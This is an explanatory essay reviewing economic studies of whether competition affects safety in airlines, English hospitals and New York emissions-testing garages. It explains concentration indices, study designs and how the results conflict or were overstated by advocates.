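# Why studies of competition and safety are hard to interpret and to apply elsewhere

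## What studies of competition and safety measure

Economists have asked for decades whether firms that face more competition sell less safe products. Most of the evidence comes from airlines, hospitals, nuclear power and vehicle inspection. In these industries a lapse can kill people, and competition has changed over time or differs from place to place, so researchers can compare safety at different levels of competition. Both people who fear a race to build advanced AI and people who think that fear is overblown now cite the results. The results conflict, and much of the conflict arises because researchers defined competition and harm differently and compared different sets of firms.

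Governments regulate firms in these industries in two easily confused ways. Economic regulation controls prices, routes and entry into a market. Safety regulation sets rules on design, maintenance, training and operation, and enforces them through inspection. In American aviation, the Civil Aeronautics Board handled economic regulation and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handled safety. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it removed the economic controls and left the FAA in place. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a survey of the early research on airline safety, describes rules that set minimum levels both for what carriers put into safety and for how they perform. Where inspectors enforce such a minimum, or safety floor, well, competition can push a careless airline down to it but not below it. Studies of deregulated airlines therefore examine competition above a safety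 floor.

### What "more competition" has meant

In studies of aviation, "competition" refers to the end of price and entry controls, a legal change that affected every large American airline at once. In studies of hospitals and of garages that test vehicles for the state, it usually means the number of rivals a patient or driver could reach instead. In nuclear power, a number of American states opened electricity generation to competition from the late 1990s, and utilities sold many of their reactors. The utilities had earned a regulated rate meant to cover their costs, while the new owners earn the market price of power. A new owner may have no more nearby rivals than the old one had, but it now loses revenue for every hour of lost output.

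Some airline researchers measure profit margins instead of competition. They reason that competition lowers margins and that low margins tempt carriers to skimp on safety, an argument Rose traces to advocates of renewed regulation.

Where researchers want a number for competition itself, they often use market concentration, the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. Take an invented city with three hospitals: Northgate treats 50 per cent of the patients, Riverside 30 per cent and St Anne's 20 per cent. The index is

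50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

A market where one hospital treated every patient would score 10,000, and a market of many tiny providers would score close to zero. American competition authorities, under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the invented city scores 3,800. If Riverside and St Anne's merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200, to 5,000.

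Counting hospitals is simpler than calculating a concentration index, but it treats a city with three equal hospitals (an index of 3,333) the same as one where one hospital has 90 per cent of the market and two have 5 per cent each (8,150). The index has a weakness too, because the researcher must first decide where the market ends. Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, a review of research on the English National Health Service (NHS), describe one common method, which is to draw a circle around a hospital wide enough to hold, say, 90 per cent of its patients and treat every hospital inside as a competitor. If a hospital's excellent surgeons attract patients from far away, its circle grows to include more hospitals, and it appears to face more competition. Good care has then produced the measured competition, but a researcher may wrongly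 conclude that competition produced the good care. Bevan and Skellern favour using geography and population to predict where patients would go, then calculating concentration from those predictions.

### How researchers count harm

*§ 830.2 Definitions*, in the online edition of United States federal regulations (eCFR), defines an aircraft accident as an occurrence between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left, in which someone dies or is seriously injured or the aircraft receives substantial damage. An incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect the safety of operations. Some classifications might surprise a layman. A flight counts as an accident if a cabin attendant breaks an ankle in turbulence, but not if the only injury is a simple fracture of a toe. A jet that loses one engine and lands safely on the other, with nobody hurt, has had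 an incident, because the rule excludes the failure of a single engine from "substantial damage".

Incidents are far more numerous than accidents, which makes them attractive to researchers with small samples, but someone has to report them. Rose mentions evidence that airlines new to the market reported fewer near mid-air collisions than established ones, and she cautions that the new airlines may have reported a smaller share of those that occurred. Counts of rule violations have a similar problem, since inspectors will tend to find more violations at a firm they visit twice as often.

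Studies of hospital competition most often measure deaths after a heart attack. Ambulances generally take these patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so the patients don't choose where to go. Bevan and Skellern explain that researchers use these deaths as a guide to the quality of the whole hospital, and that the lack of choice is partly an advantage because a good hospital cannot attract a different kind of heart-attack patient. Hospitals do compete for planned surgery, but deaths around it are too rare to be a useful measure.

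None of these counts means much without exposure, the amount of activity at risk. Suppose that in one year 48 of 400 heart-attack patients die at Northgate and 26 of 200 die at Hillford, an invented hospital that stands alone in a distant rural county. Northgate has more deaths but a lower death rate (events divided by exposure), at 12 per cent compared with Hillford's 13 per cent. For violations the exposure would be inspections, and for nuclear plants it would be reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

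The measure of exposure a study uses can change the size of its finding, as Rose shows with figures from the economists Oster and Zorn. After deregulation, small commuter airlines replaced jets on many routes to small towns. Between 1979 and 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, more than three times the rate of 0.38 for the large established carriers. But the commuter airlines that replaced jets were typically the larger ones, whose rate was 0.67, and they flew more directly. Risk depends mostly on the number of take-offs, and on a sample of 60 such routes the average number per trip fell from 1.59 by jet to 1.30 by commuter airline. Deaths per million trips were therefore about 0.60 by jet (0.38 × 1.59) and 0.87 by commuter airline (0.67 × 1.30), which is less than 50% higher.

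### Four designs and one invented reform

Suppose the government has always assigned patients to hospitals and now lets them choose. Northgate now has to compete with Riverside and St Anne's, while Hillford, which has no other hospital nearby, faces no new competition. The city's concentration index may not change in the first year, even though competition has increased. Heart-attack deaths per 100 patients are as follows.

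| Hospital | Year before the reform | Four years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 12.0 | 10.0 | −2.0 |
| Hillford | 13.0 | 11.5 | −1.5 |

A **before-and-after** study looks at Northgate alone and finds a fall of 2 points. Because medicine improves anyway, a careful researcher extends the earlier trend. If Northgate's rate had already been falling by half a point a year, it would have reached 10 without any reform, and the estimated effect is zero. Rose uses this approach for the airlines, fitting a trend to accident rates up to 1977 and checking whether later years depart from it. The method works only if the old trend would have continued without the reform, and it cannot separate the reform from anything else that began at the same time.

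The second design is a **comparison of firms** at one date. Four years after the reform, Northgate's death rate is 1.5 points below Hillford's, but it was already a point lower before the reform began, so the gap is not a reliable measure of competition's effect. City and country hospitals differ in their patients, their staff and the length of the ambulance ride. Researchers call such differences selection when they predate the competition. Statistical controls help only with recorded traits.

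**Difference-in-differences** combines the two comparisons. Northgate improved by 2 points and Hillford, which had no new competition, by 1.5. The researcher assumes that without the reform Northgate would have improved as much as Hillford did, and attributes the remaining half a point to the reform. This removes the effects of permanent differences between the hospitals and of improvements common to both. According to Bevan and Skellern, the estimate is valid only if the researcher has dealt with the possibilities that the hospitals were already on different trends and that some other change affected deaths at the same time. A new cardiac unit that opened in the city in the year of the reform, for example, would make the estimate unreliable. The half point amounts to two deaths a year among Northgate's 400 patients, which chance could easily produce. A study can be soundly designed and still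 lack the statistical power to detect so small an effect.

With **fixed effects**, the researcher follows many hospitals for many years and gives each its own baseline. The researcher then checks whether Northgate did better or worse than its own average in the years when it had more rivals than usual. Hillford's competition never changes, so with hospital baselines alone it contributes nothing and the answer is again 2 points. If the researcher also adds a baseline for each year, to account for progress common to all hospitals, the two-hospital example gives the difference-in-differences answer of half a point. The method is most useful when rivals open and close in many places at different dates. It removes the effect of every permanent trait, recorded or not, but does not adjust for traits that change.

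The choice of safety measure can change a study's conclusion. Rose reports that airlines with more operating experience had at most slightly fewer total accidents, and that this difference disappeared when she controlled for each carrier's average accident rate. But she found that experience had a strong effect on fatal accidents and on incidents.

### Why theory leaves the sign open

One might hope that economic theory would say which answer to expect. The traditional model in law and economics implies that competition has no effect on safety at all. Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, set it out as follows. Let x be the care a firm takes, c(x) the cost of producing one unit with that care, and h(x) the expected harm from one unit. If the law makes the firm compensate victims, each unit costs it c(x) + h(x). If the law does not, buyers who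 know the risk will pay h(x) less for the product, which comes to the same thing. Profit on q units is therefore

(P(q) − c(x) − h(x)) × q,

where P(q) is the price buyers would pay if the product were harmless. Whatever the value of q, the firm does best by choosing the care that makes c(x) + h(x) as small as possible. A monopolist and a firm with a hundred rivals choose the same x. A monitor that adds £20 to the cost of each hospital stay and prevents £30 of harm is worth buying at Northgate and at Hillford alike.

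The result depends on its assumptions, and Daughety and Reinganum relax some of them. Suppose safety is a fixed investment rather than a cost per unit, such as a £200,000 training simulator that prevents £30 of harm per patient. The simulator pays for itself at about 6,700 patients. If the invented city has 10,000 patients, a single hospital would buy it, but Northgate, with 5,000, would not. So in their model, each firm invests less in safety when there are more firms. Competition can also become fiercer because the firms' products become closer substitutes. In that case safety falls at first, because buyers will pay less for any one product and each firm's output shrinks. Once the products are similar enough, safety rises again, because a safer product takes many customers from rivals. Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, add reputation and find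 that closer substitutes reduce what a firm gains by protecting its good name. They conclude that the relation between competition and product liability depends on how one measures competition.

All of this assumes that buyers have some idea of how safe a product is. Buyers of hospital care may not, and the effect of competition then depends heavily on who sets the price. If the government pays every hospital £3,000 for an operation that costs £2,500, each extra patient brings in £500. Hospitals can't undercut each other, so they can attract patients only by offering something better, and they will offer better care if patients can recognise it. If hospitals instead set their own prices and sell to health authorities that can observe prices and waiting times but not death rates, a hospital can win a contract by cutting its price and waiting times, and the buyer won't notice if it pays for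 this by employing fewer nurses on the wards. English hospitals have worked under both arrangements, and studies of the two periods report opposite effects of competition on deaths.

Neither prediction is certain to hold even in its own setting. Bevan and Skellern cite evidence that English patients made little use of published information on quality, and relied on their own experience and on their family doctor, who often had no better data. They also think it plausible that managers who compete for planned surgery will neglect the rest of the hospital. Airline passengers are no better placed to judge maintenance, though they do respond to crashes. Rose reports that after a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, one in three passengers who booked in the first two weeks on a sample of 14 routes avoided that type of aircraft, but within eight weeks bookings had recovered to within 10 per cent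 of their previous level.

Theory does not settle how competition affects safety, and four study designs can give different results for the same hospitals, so economists and their readers have come to three views. Some think competition has been harmless, because accident rates kept falling after governments removed economic controls. Others think it is harmful, because firms under pressure on price or profit spend less on the care that buyers cannot see. Sceptics think most of the designs cannot settle the question, because accidents are too rare and too much else changed along with competition.

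## The case that competition has not made products less safe

People who think competition has been harmless argue that accidents are bad for business. An airline that crashes pays more for insurance and loses bookings, and an electricity company loses sales while its reactor is shut down. They argue that a firm competing on price therefore still has good reason to spend money on safety, and may have more reason than a protected one. American airlines kept getting safer after deregulation in 1978. They also cite the reactors that utilities sold to competing owners, and English heart-attack deaths in the years when hospitals competed at fixed prices.

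### What carelessness costs a firm

*Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose 1987) describes three groups that can make carelessness expensive for an airline even if no inspector notices it. Insurers set liability premiums according to risk, so an airline that spends less on safety may have higher total costs. Passengers may avoid an airline with a bad reputation. Pilots and flight attendants fly far more than any customer, and they will resist cuts or demand higher pay for the extra danger. Even an airline close to bankruptcy has a reason to be careful, because failing carriers tended to merge with or sell themselves to a rival, and a recent crash would lower the price.

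Economists have tried to measure these costs. Rose's 1991 survey reports an estimate by Mitchell and Maloney that an airline at fault in a crash pays extra liability premiums over the next five years that add up to about 90 per cent of its annual premium before the crash. Total insurance increases averaged about $10 million in 1990 dollars. Borenstein and Zimmerman studied bookings after 13 fatal accidents between 1978 and 1985, and found that the airline involved lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, value a loss of that size at about $40 million for an average jet airline. Share prices also fall after fatal crashes.

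Borenstein and Zimmerman found virtually no loss of bookings after accidents between 1960 and 1977, when the government still controlled fares and routes. That contrast supports the idea that competition makes carelessness more expensive, but the later estimate is at best on the edge of statistical significance. Rose also points out that a mild reaction from passengers is hard to interpret. If an airline is as safe as its passengers expect, they learn little from a single crash and have no reason to leave, though they might desert an airline that cut corners. They would react just as mildly if they paid no attention to safety.

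McKenzie (1991), an advocate of deregulation, takes the argument further in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, an article in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board used to help airlines in financial trouble. Once it closed, bankruptcy became a real threat and owners had more to lose from a crash. McKenzie also suggests, without direct evidence, that regulated airlines, unable to compete on fares, may have spent money on meals and films that would otherwise have gone into safety. His better evidence comes from insurers, who lose money if they misjudge the risk. He reports that airline insurance rates were 22 per cent below what they would have been without deregulation, though this figure depends on an estimate of what insurers would have charged had regulation continued. Morrison and Winston, of the Brookings Institution,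 concluded that insurers believed flying had become safer.

### The American accident record

McKenzie's simplest evidence is a comparison of yearly averages for the major airlines on domestic routes.

| Yearly average | 1955–77 | 1978–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| Fatal accidents | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Deaths | 168.2 | 121.9 |

Airlines carried far more people in the later period, so the risk to each passenger fell by more than these figures suggest. But accidents had been falling since the 1950s, so the table alone cannot show what deregulation did.

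Rose's work deals with this problem. In the 1987 paper she took the accidents of large American carriers from 1955 to 1986 and fitted the equation

ln(accident rate) = B₀ + B₁ × time + B₂ × deregulation,

where "deregulation" is 1 from 1978 onwards and 0 before. B₁ captures the long-run decline, and B₂ shows whether accidents after 1978 were above or below the level that the decline would predict. Accidents per departure fell by 6.4 per cent a year, a pace that halves the rate roughly every eleven years. After deregulation the number of accidents was about 30 per cent below trend. Accidents per departure and fatal accidents were also below trend, but by amounts that could be chance. When she fitted the trend to 1955–77 alone and extended it, actual accident rates came out close to the prediction or a little lower. She attributes the long decline mainly to technology, such as radar, jet engines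 and better landing aids, and she claims only "weak evidence" of an improvement after 1978.

Her 1991 survey extended the data to 1990 and again found no significant effect of deregulation. But accident rates in 1987–90 were slightly above the old trend, and she could not tell whether this was ordinary variation or a real rise in risk. She doubted that anyone should blame deregulation for an effect that took ten years to appear, but she recommended watching the figures for a few more years. McKenzie's article, published the same summer, quotes her earlier finding for 1978–86 and does not mention that accident rates were above trend in the next four years.

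Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, looked at later years, up to 1996. When he repeated the regressions, he found no break in the trend. But when he extended the 1960–78 trend, he found that accidents per departure had levelled off and were now well above it. Passenger deaths per mile stayed on their trend until a run of very deadly crashes in 1994–96. They had stayed on trend partly because the average journey had grown by 20 per cent, which spread the risk of each take-off over more miles. Savage thinks accidents levelled off because aviation safety technology had stood still since 1980, and calls it "a stretch" to blame deregulation for this. I find his explanation plausible, but it is a judgement about what would have happened under regulation, and the accident figures alone cannot confirm it.

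Barnett and Higgins measured the risk to passengers instead, weighting each fatal accident by the share of passengers killed. According to Rose's survey, they found that the average "death risk per flight" on American domestic jets fell by about two-thirds, from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Flying also became safer worldwide. According to Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020), which reports later work by Barnett, the worldwide rate fell from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one per 750,000 in 1978–87. The American improvement is good evidence that deregulation did not stop progress, but because the worldwide rate was also falling, it is poor evidence that deregulation made flying safer.

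Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, say that the improvement in safety "would probably have been greater still" without deregulation. They blame the jet airlines that entered the market after 1978, though comparing these airlines with established ones has its own problems. Deseret News' *Risks of air travel in U.S. are tiny despite deregulation, study says* reports their estimate that the risk would have been about 35 per cent lower without deregulation.

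*Safe Passage* (1990), a short item in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, leaves out this conclusion about deregulation. It credits Barnett and Higgins with showing that air travel was "both cheaper and safer than it has ever been", and gives the risk on "U.S. airlines" in 1977–86 as 1 in 10.6 million. Their abstract gives almost the same figure, roughly one in eleven million, for the established trunk airlines only. *Reason* seems to have applied the record of the safest group to all U.S. airlines.

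McKenzie disputes Barnett and Higgins's conclusion. They assume that without deregulation every passenger would have faced the risk of the established airlines, 1 in 11.8 million. He argues that deregulation may have made the established airlines safer, for instance because they flew more and gained experience. He adds that regulators were already relaxing their control in the 1970s and might have admitted new airlines anyway. Both points are fair, and they show that the estimated harm depends on an assumption, but they don't show that the harm was zero.

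### Where advocates went beyond the data

McKenzie and Shughart, in *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, expected to find harm. They analysed deaths on scheduled domestic flights from 1972 to 1986, allowing for the number of air-traffic controllers and safety inspectors, the miles flown and the general downward trend. Like Rose, they found no detectable effect of deregulation. They then reason that because deregulation increased travel without detectably changing the number of deaths, it must have lowered deaths per mile. They rightly call this tentative, because it assumes that an effect they failed to detect does not exist.

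Another argument is that cheaper fares save lives by attracting people who would otherwise drive, which is much more dangerous than flying. McKenzie and the economist John Warner estimated that deregulation prevented nearly 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose found this too high, since it would mean that most of the growth in air travel came from people giving up car journeys. She calculated that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any of the previous ten years. McKenzie's own conservative calculation, which uses FAA figures, gives only 27 lives saved a year. Savage estimates that 200 to 300 lives are saved on the roads each year, compared with 9 to 12 extra deaths in aviation.

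This may be the best argument for airline deregulation as a policy, but it doesn't support the claim that competition left the product as safe as before. Savage accepts that flying became slightly more dangerous than it would have been without deregulation, but still thinks that travellers gained. The same argument applies only to industries that draw their new customers away from something more dangerous.

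### Causes of accidents and the care of engines

Accident totals might hide a decline in care if other things were improving. If competition had led airlines to skimp, one would expect more accidents from broken equipment and tired or poorly trained pilots, and no particular change in accidents from bad weather. Oster and Zorn, whose work Rose's 1991 survey describes, checked this by using the official briefs on domestic accidents to class each accident by the event that started it. If an engine failed and the pilot then made a mistake, the crash would count as an equipment failure.

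Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, total accidents per million departures fell by 54 per cent among the trunk and local-service airlines. Accidents that began with pilot error, controller error or the behaviour of other aircraft fell by at least as much, and those that began with equipment failure fell by 71 per cent. Because the rate of equipment-failure accidents fell to 29 per cent of its earlier level and the total rate fell to 46 per cent, the share of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by more than a third (0.29 ÷ 0.46 = 0.63).

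This is better evidence than the totals because it concerns the failures that an airline under pressure would be most likely to allow. But airlines were also flying more reliable aircraft, and better engines would reduce equipment failures even at a company that had cut its maintenance. Oster and Zorn's figures cannot separate the effects of aircraft reliability and maintenance.

Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, provides more direct evidence of what airlines did. He obtained from the manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, the complete histories of 42 jet engines operated by seven airlines. Overhauls cost money and take engines out of service, and Kennet found that engines ran for significantly more hours between major overhauls after deregulation. Deregulation was a significant factor in this change after he controlled for other influences. He also found that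 deregulation had not increased the chance of an engine shutting down in flight, so the longer intervals alone don't show that airlines were cutting corners.

Kennet's *A Structural Model of Aircraft Engine Maintenance* (1994) suggests that airlines had learned to schedule maintenance more efficiently. It models a manager who weighs the cost of an overhaul now against the risk of a failure later, and sends the engine in when waiting becomes the more expensive choice. The model fits the engine histories after deregulation but not those before it. This suggests that regulated airlines were using some basis other than cost to schedule overhauls, and that some of the work may have added expense without adding safety.

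Kennet's finding shows that less spending on safety does not always mean less safety. But with 42 engines, a small rise in shutdowns could easily go unnoticed. A shutdown alone counts only as an incident, and the study provides little evidence about pilot training or the upkeep of the rest of the aircraft.

### Competition and corporate violations

The evidence so far is old and comes from one industry. *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, by Chen, Su and colleagues, is more recent and much broader. It covers 8,427 American companies listed on the stock market between 2000 and 2018, excluding banks and utilities, and examines whether those under more competitive pressure break the law less often.

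Their measure of competition, fluidity, comes from the annual reports in which listed companies must describe their products. It compares the words a firm uses with the words its rivals are adding or dropping. If a company sells wireless heart monitors and its rivals start to write about them too, the company's score rises. Unlike the concentration index, the score can differ between two firms in the same industry.

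The data on violations come from Violation Tracker, a database of penalties that federal agencies and the Justice Department have imposed. The sample contains 39,325 violations by 1,318 firms, and Chen and colleagues count every other firm as having no violations. Workplace safety accounts for 39.5 per cent of the violations, railway safety for 22.5 per cent, pollution for 15 per cent and aviation safety for 6.9 per cent. Consumer protection accounts for less than 1 per cent.

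The main comparison is between firms in the same industry, adjusting for the year and for each firm's size, debt, growth prospects, physical assets and profits. Firms whose fluidity was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) paid penalties 31.5 per cent lower, or about $49,000 a year less. Chen and colleagues calculate the percentage by multiplying the effect of one point of fluidity by the standard deviation, 3.55. Compounding the effect instead gives 28 per cent, which is not much different in practice.

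This comparison does not measure each firm against its own past, so a permanent trait of firms in crowded markets could explain the result. The second test partly addresses this problem by using sharp cuts in US import tariffs, which suddenly expose firms in the affected industry to more foreign competition. Chen and colleagues identified 36 such cuts, each at least three times the typical cut in its industry, and used difference-in-differences to compare affected firms with others over the three years before and the three years after. Affected firms' penalties fell by about 18.6 per cent relative to the comparison group. The result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and these firms' penalties seem to have been falling slightly before the cuts, though that could be chance.

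Modern evidence also supports the argument about reputation. Companies with violations had slower sales growth, and the gap was much wider in competitive markets, where customers can easily go elsewhere. Firms under more competitive pressure also reported fewer worker injuries. But violators tend to be older and larger, and such companies often grow slowly for other reasons.

The results are less encouraging for product safety when broken down by type of violation. The same one-standard-deviation rise in fluidity is associated with penalties just under a fifth lower for offences against employees, but only about 3.5 per cent lower for offences against customers. The customer estimate is the most relevant to product safety, although the rarity of these penalties pulls it towards zero. Chen and colleagues also found that competition was associated with fewer harmful practices but had no significant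 association with voluntary good ones, as one would expect if competitive firms take care to obey the rules but do no more than the rules require.

In the paper, the researchers write that they "remain cautious about making causal claims" and call their findings robust associations. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, their own earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, described competition as "an effective deterrent to corporate misconduct" and suggested that governments could promote competition to reduce misconduct. Anyone who quotes the summary instead of the paper will overstate what the researchers now say they have shown.

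## The case that competition makes products less safe

People who think competition harms safety accept that a crash hurts an airline, but they point out that most lapses never cause one, while cutting corners saves money every month. Their best evidence comes from garages that test vehicle emissions in New York and from English hospitals in the 1990s. In both, researchers found slightly worse results where there were more rivals nearby.

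### Four ways competition could erode safety

Buyers often can't tell which product is safer, so they won't pay more for it. Suppose Northgate and Riverside, the hospitals in the invented city, each spend £2,500 on a hip operation, including £100 for extra nurses who prevent £150 of harm per patient. A health authority that could see this benefit would pay the £100. But if the authority sees only prices, Riverside can win its patients by dropping the extra nurses and quoting £2,400, and Northgate must then do the same or lose the contract. Hillford has no rival within reach, so it can keep its extra nurses. It gains no money from them either, though, and will keep them only if its doctors and managers care about patients. In this account, competition does harm by removing the spare money that let well-meaning managers pay for safety that buyers didn't notice.

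A firm that is short of cash may postpone maintenance even when waiting costs more in the end. For example, an airline might be able to overhaul an engine for £1 million now or £1.1 million next year. Waiting adds one percentage point to the chance of a failure that would cost the airline £20 million, so the average cost of waiting is £1.3 million next year (£1.1 million + 1% × £20 million). If the airline can borrow at 10 per cent, it would repay £1.1 million next year for an overhaul today, so it does the work now. If lenders distrust the airline and charge 40 per cent, it would repay £1.4 million, so it waits. Competition lowers the profits that the airline could have used to pay for the work without borrowing. Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents fits this account, though accidents also reduce profits.

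Firms close to bankruptcy have another reason to take risks, because they cannot lose more than they own. Suppose a haulier carries petrol past people's houses. A spill would do £10 million of damage, and better valves costing £60,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a spill by one percentage point. The valves would prevent £100,000 of expected damage a year, so they are worth buying. A haulier with £8 million of assets expects to save £80,000 a year and buys them. If competition shrinks its assets to £2 million, it expects to save only £20,000 a year, so it doesn't buy them. Compulsory insurance would weaken this effect, since the insurer has to pay for the whole spill and will charge a careless haulier more.

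Who suffers the harm also matters. Customers can pay less for a product they know is dangerous, but the haulier's neighbours buy nothing from it, so they can't put this pressure on it. Daughety and Reinganum, in *Markets, torts and social inefficiency*, find that firms spend too little on safety if outsiders bear uncompensated losses, even under the traditional assumption that safety adds only to the cost of each unit.

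Customers may even reward a firm for breaking a rule that protects others. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a passenger who asks a taxi driver to speed to the airport. The passenger knows what he is getting, and other road users bear much of the risk. If one driver refuses and another agrees, the law-abiding driver loses the fare. The paper also cites research on American liver transplants, in which hospitals facing competition admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily, so that they would seem sicker and move up the waiting list. Bond-rating agencies gave more generous ratings after a third agency entered the market, since the companies that issue the bonds pay for the ratings.

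### Vehicle emissions tests in New York

Bennett and colleagues looked for this behaviour among the private garages that New York State licenses to test vehicle emissions, in work first circulated as *Competition and Illicit Quality*. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot win customers by charging less. Most owners want a pass, and garages have good reason to give them one. For example, the owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee spends about $2,200 a year on service and repairs, and roughly half of that is typically the garage's gross margin. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing such a customer means an expected loss of about $110 a year, several times the fee for the test. Failing a car may bring in some repair work, but the owner can take the car elsewhere for a second test. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely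 to return to the same garage the next year.

The study covers 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. All the cars were from model year 1996 or later, and cars of that age have a computer that monitors the engine and emissions system and stores a code when it detects a fault. To measure competition, Bennett and colleagues counted the other testing garages within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each garage. The average test took place at a garage with 1.6 such neighbours. Nearly half the garages had none, and a few had more than ten.

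The records do not show whether any particular pass was lenient, so Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from the pattern of results. They adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and postal area of the test. They then checked whether garages with more neighbours passed more cars than expected given these factors. One old Ford may pass because its owner looks after it well, but it is unlikely that the customers of garages with many neighbours all look after their cars unusually well.

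About 93 per cent of cars passed. Each additional garage nearby raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. That is a little more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. Over the whole period, this meant about 39,000 extra passes (28 million × 1.59 neighbours × 0.00089), compared with nearly two million failures. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect.

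Areas with many garages differ from areas with few in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues also compared groups of cars and garages where the temptation to cheat should differ. The figures below show the change in the pass rate, in percentage points, for each additional garage nearby. I calculated them by adding the separate coefficients in their tables.

| Group | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|
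| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Garages testing for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Garages that test only their own fleet | −0.82 |

The comparison between older and newer cars is the most informative because it suggests how garages cheated. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes with a diagnostic tool or by disconnecting the battery. The car's computer then has to repeat a set of self-checks, which takes a lot of driving. New York let cars from 2000 or earlier take the test with two checks unfinished, but allowed only one for cars from 2001 or later. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, erased the codes of failing cars in an experiment and found that half could pass under the looser rule. The stricter rule halved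 that share. Older cars made up about a third of the tests, so an effect of 0.25 points on them accounts for nearly all of the average effect. But Bennett and colleagues compared all the older cars with all the newer ones, not just those built shortly before and after the change. Some of the difference may therefore come from age, since older cars fail more often and so give garages more failures to hide.

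The lack of an effect on luxury cars is what one would expect if garages were lenient to keep customers, because luxury-car owners are less likely to switch garages. The result for fleet garages is harder to interpret. Each of these garages tests vehicles for a single owner, such as a city government or a utility, and has no customers to lose, so nearby rivals should not affect its pass rate. But the pass rate at fleet garages fell by 0.82 points for each neighbour, nine times the size of the main effect and in the opposite direction. Bennett and colleagues take the absence of an increase as support for their explanation. Fleet garages did only about 133,000 of the tests, and their vehicles may be unusual, but something other than competition is evidently affecting pass rates in areas with many garages. If it lowers pass rates at ordinary garages too, the main estimate is too small.

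Bennett and colleagues described cheating as a way of entering a market because new garages responded most strongly to competition. But new garages with no neighbours had a pass rate 0.96 points lower than established garages. Each neighbour narrowed that gap by 0.22 points, so a new garage would need more than four neighbours to be more lenient than an established one. Most had fewer, so the typical new garage was probably stricter than the typical established one.

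Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the relationship is causal, because nobody assigned rivals to garages at random. Garages close together might, for instance, learn tricks from one another.

### What the garages offer that airlines do not

The New York study could find a very small effect because it covered 28 million tests, about 7 per cent of which ended in failure. One extra rival changed the number of failures by about 1.3 per cent. By McKenzie's count, the major American airlines had 21.6 accidents a year on domestic routes after deregulation, so a change of 1.3 per cent would be one accident every three or four years. No researcher could distinguish that from luck. Cars tested at the same garage face the same inspectors and rivals, so the 28 million tests are not independent of one another, but the margin of error given above takes account of this.

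The garages also faced different amounts of competition at the same time, under the same state rules. Researchers studying airline deregulation had no unaffected group of large American airlines for comparison.

Another advantage is that the customer wants the result falsified. An airline that cheats on engine inspections has to hide it from its passengers as well as from the FAA, whereas a garage has to hide a false result only from the state. In 2010 the state audited every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but those penalties reached fewer than 2 per cent of garages. If competition can push firms below a safety floor anywhere, it should do so where customers want the cheating and inspectors seldom catch anyone. New York is therefore a good place to look for the effect, but the effect's size there is a poor guide to its size in other industries.

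### English hospitals in the 1990s

In 1991 the British government divided the NHS into buyers and sellers of care. Hospitals became separate organisations called trusts, which sold care through yearly contracts to health authorities and to family doctors who volunteered for their own budgets. The rules required each trust to charge its average cost, but earlier research by the economist Carol Propper and others found that trusts did not follow this rule for individual specialties and that prices tended to be lower where hospitals had more rivals. Buyers had reasons to look for a low price, since health authorities had a fixed sum for the year and family doctors could keep what they saved to invest in their practices. But buyers had little information on quality, and the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999.

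Hospitals negotiated prices with buyers, who could compare prices but not quality and so favored cheaper hospitals. Having more rivals made it easier for buyers to switch, which gave hospitals a stronger incentive to cut care that buyers couldn't see. If prices had been fixed, hospitals could not have attracted buyers by charging less.

Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, tested this on 202 English trusts. They measured quality by the share of heart-attack patients aged 50 or over who died in hospital within 30 days of an emergency admission. They averaged this share over three years from 1995/6 because the yearly figures fluctuate. Their main measure of competition was the number of trusts within a 30-minute drive, divided by the population of that area. This measure depends on roads and population, so a hospital's reputation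 does not affect it.

Death rates averaged 19 per cent and were about 0.9 percentage points higher at a trust facing strong competition (the 75th percentile) than at one facing little (the 25th). For an average trust, with some 320 such patients a year, this would mean about three more deaths a year. The difference is only a fifth of the typical spread in death rates between trusts. Propper and colleagues describe the effect as small and the results as preliminary.

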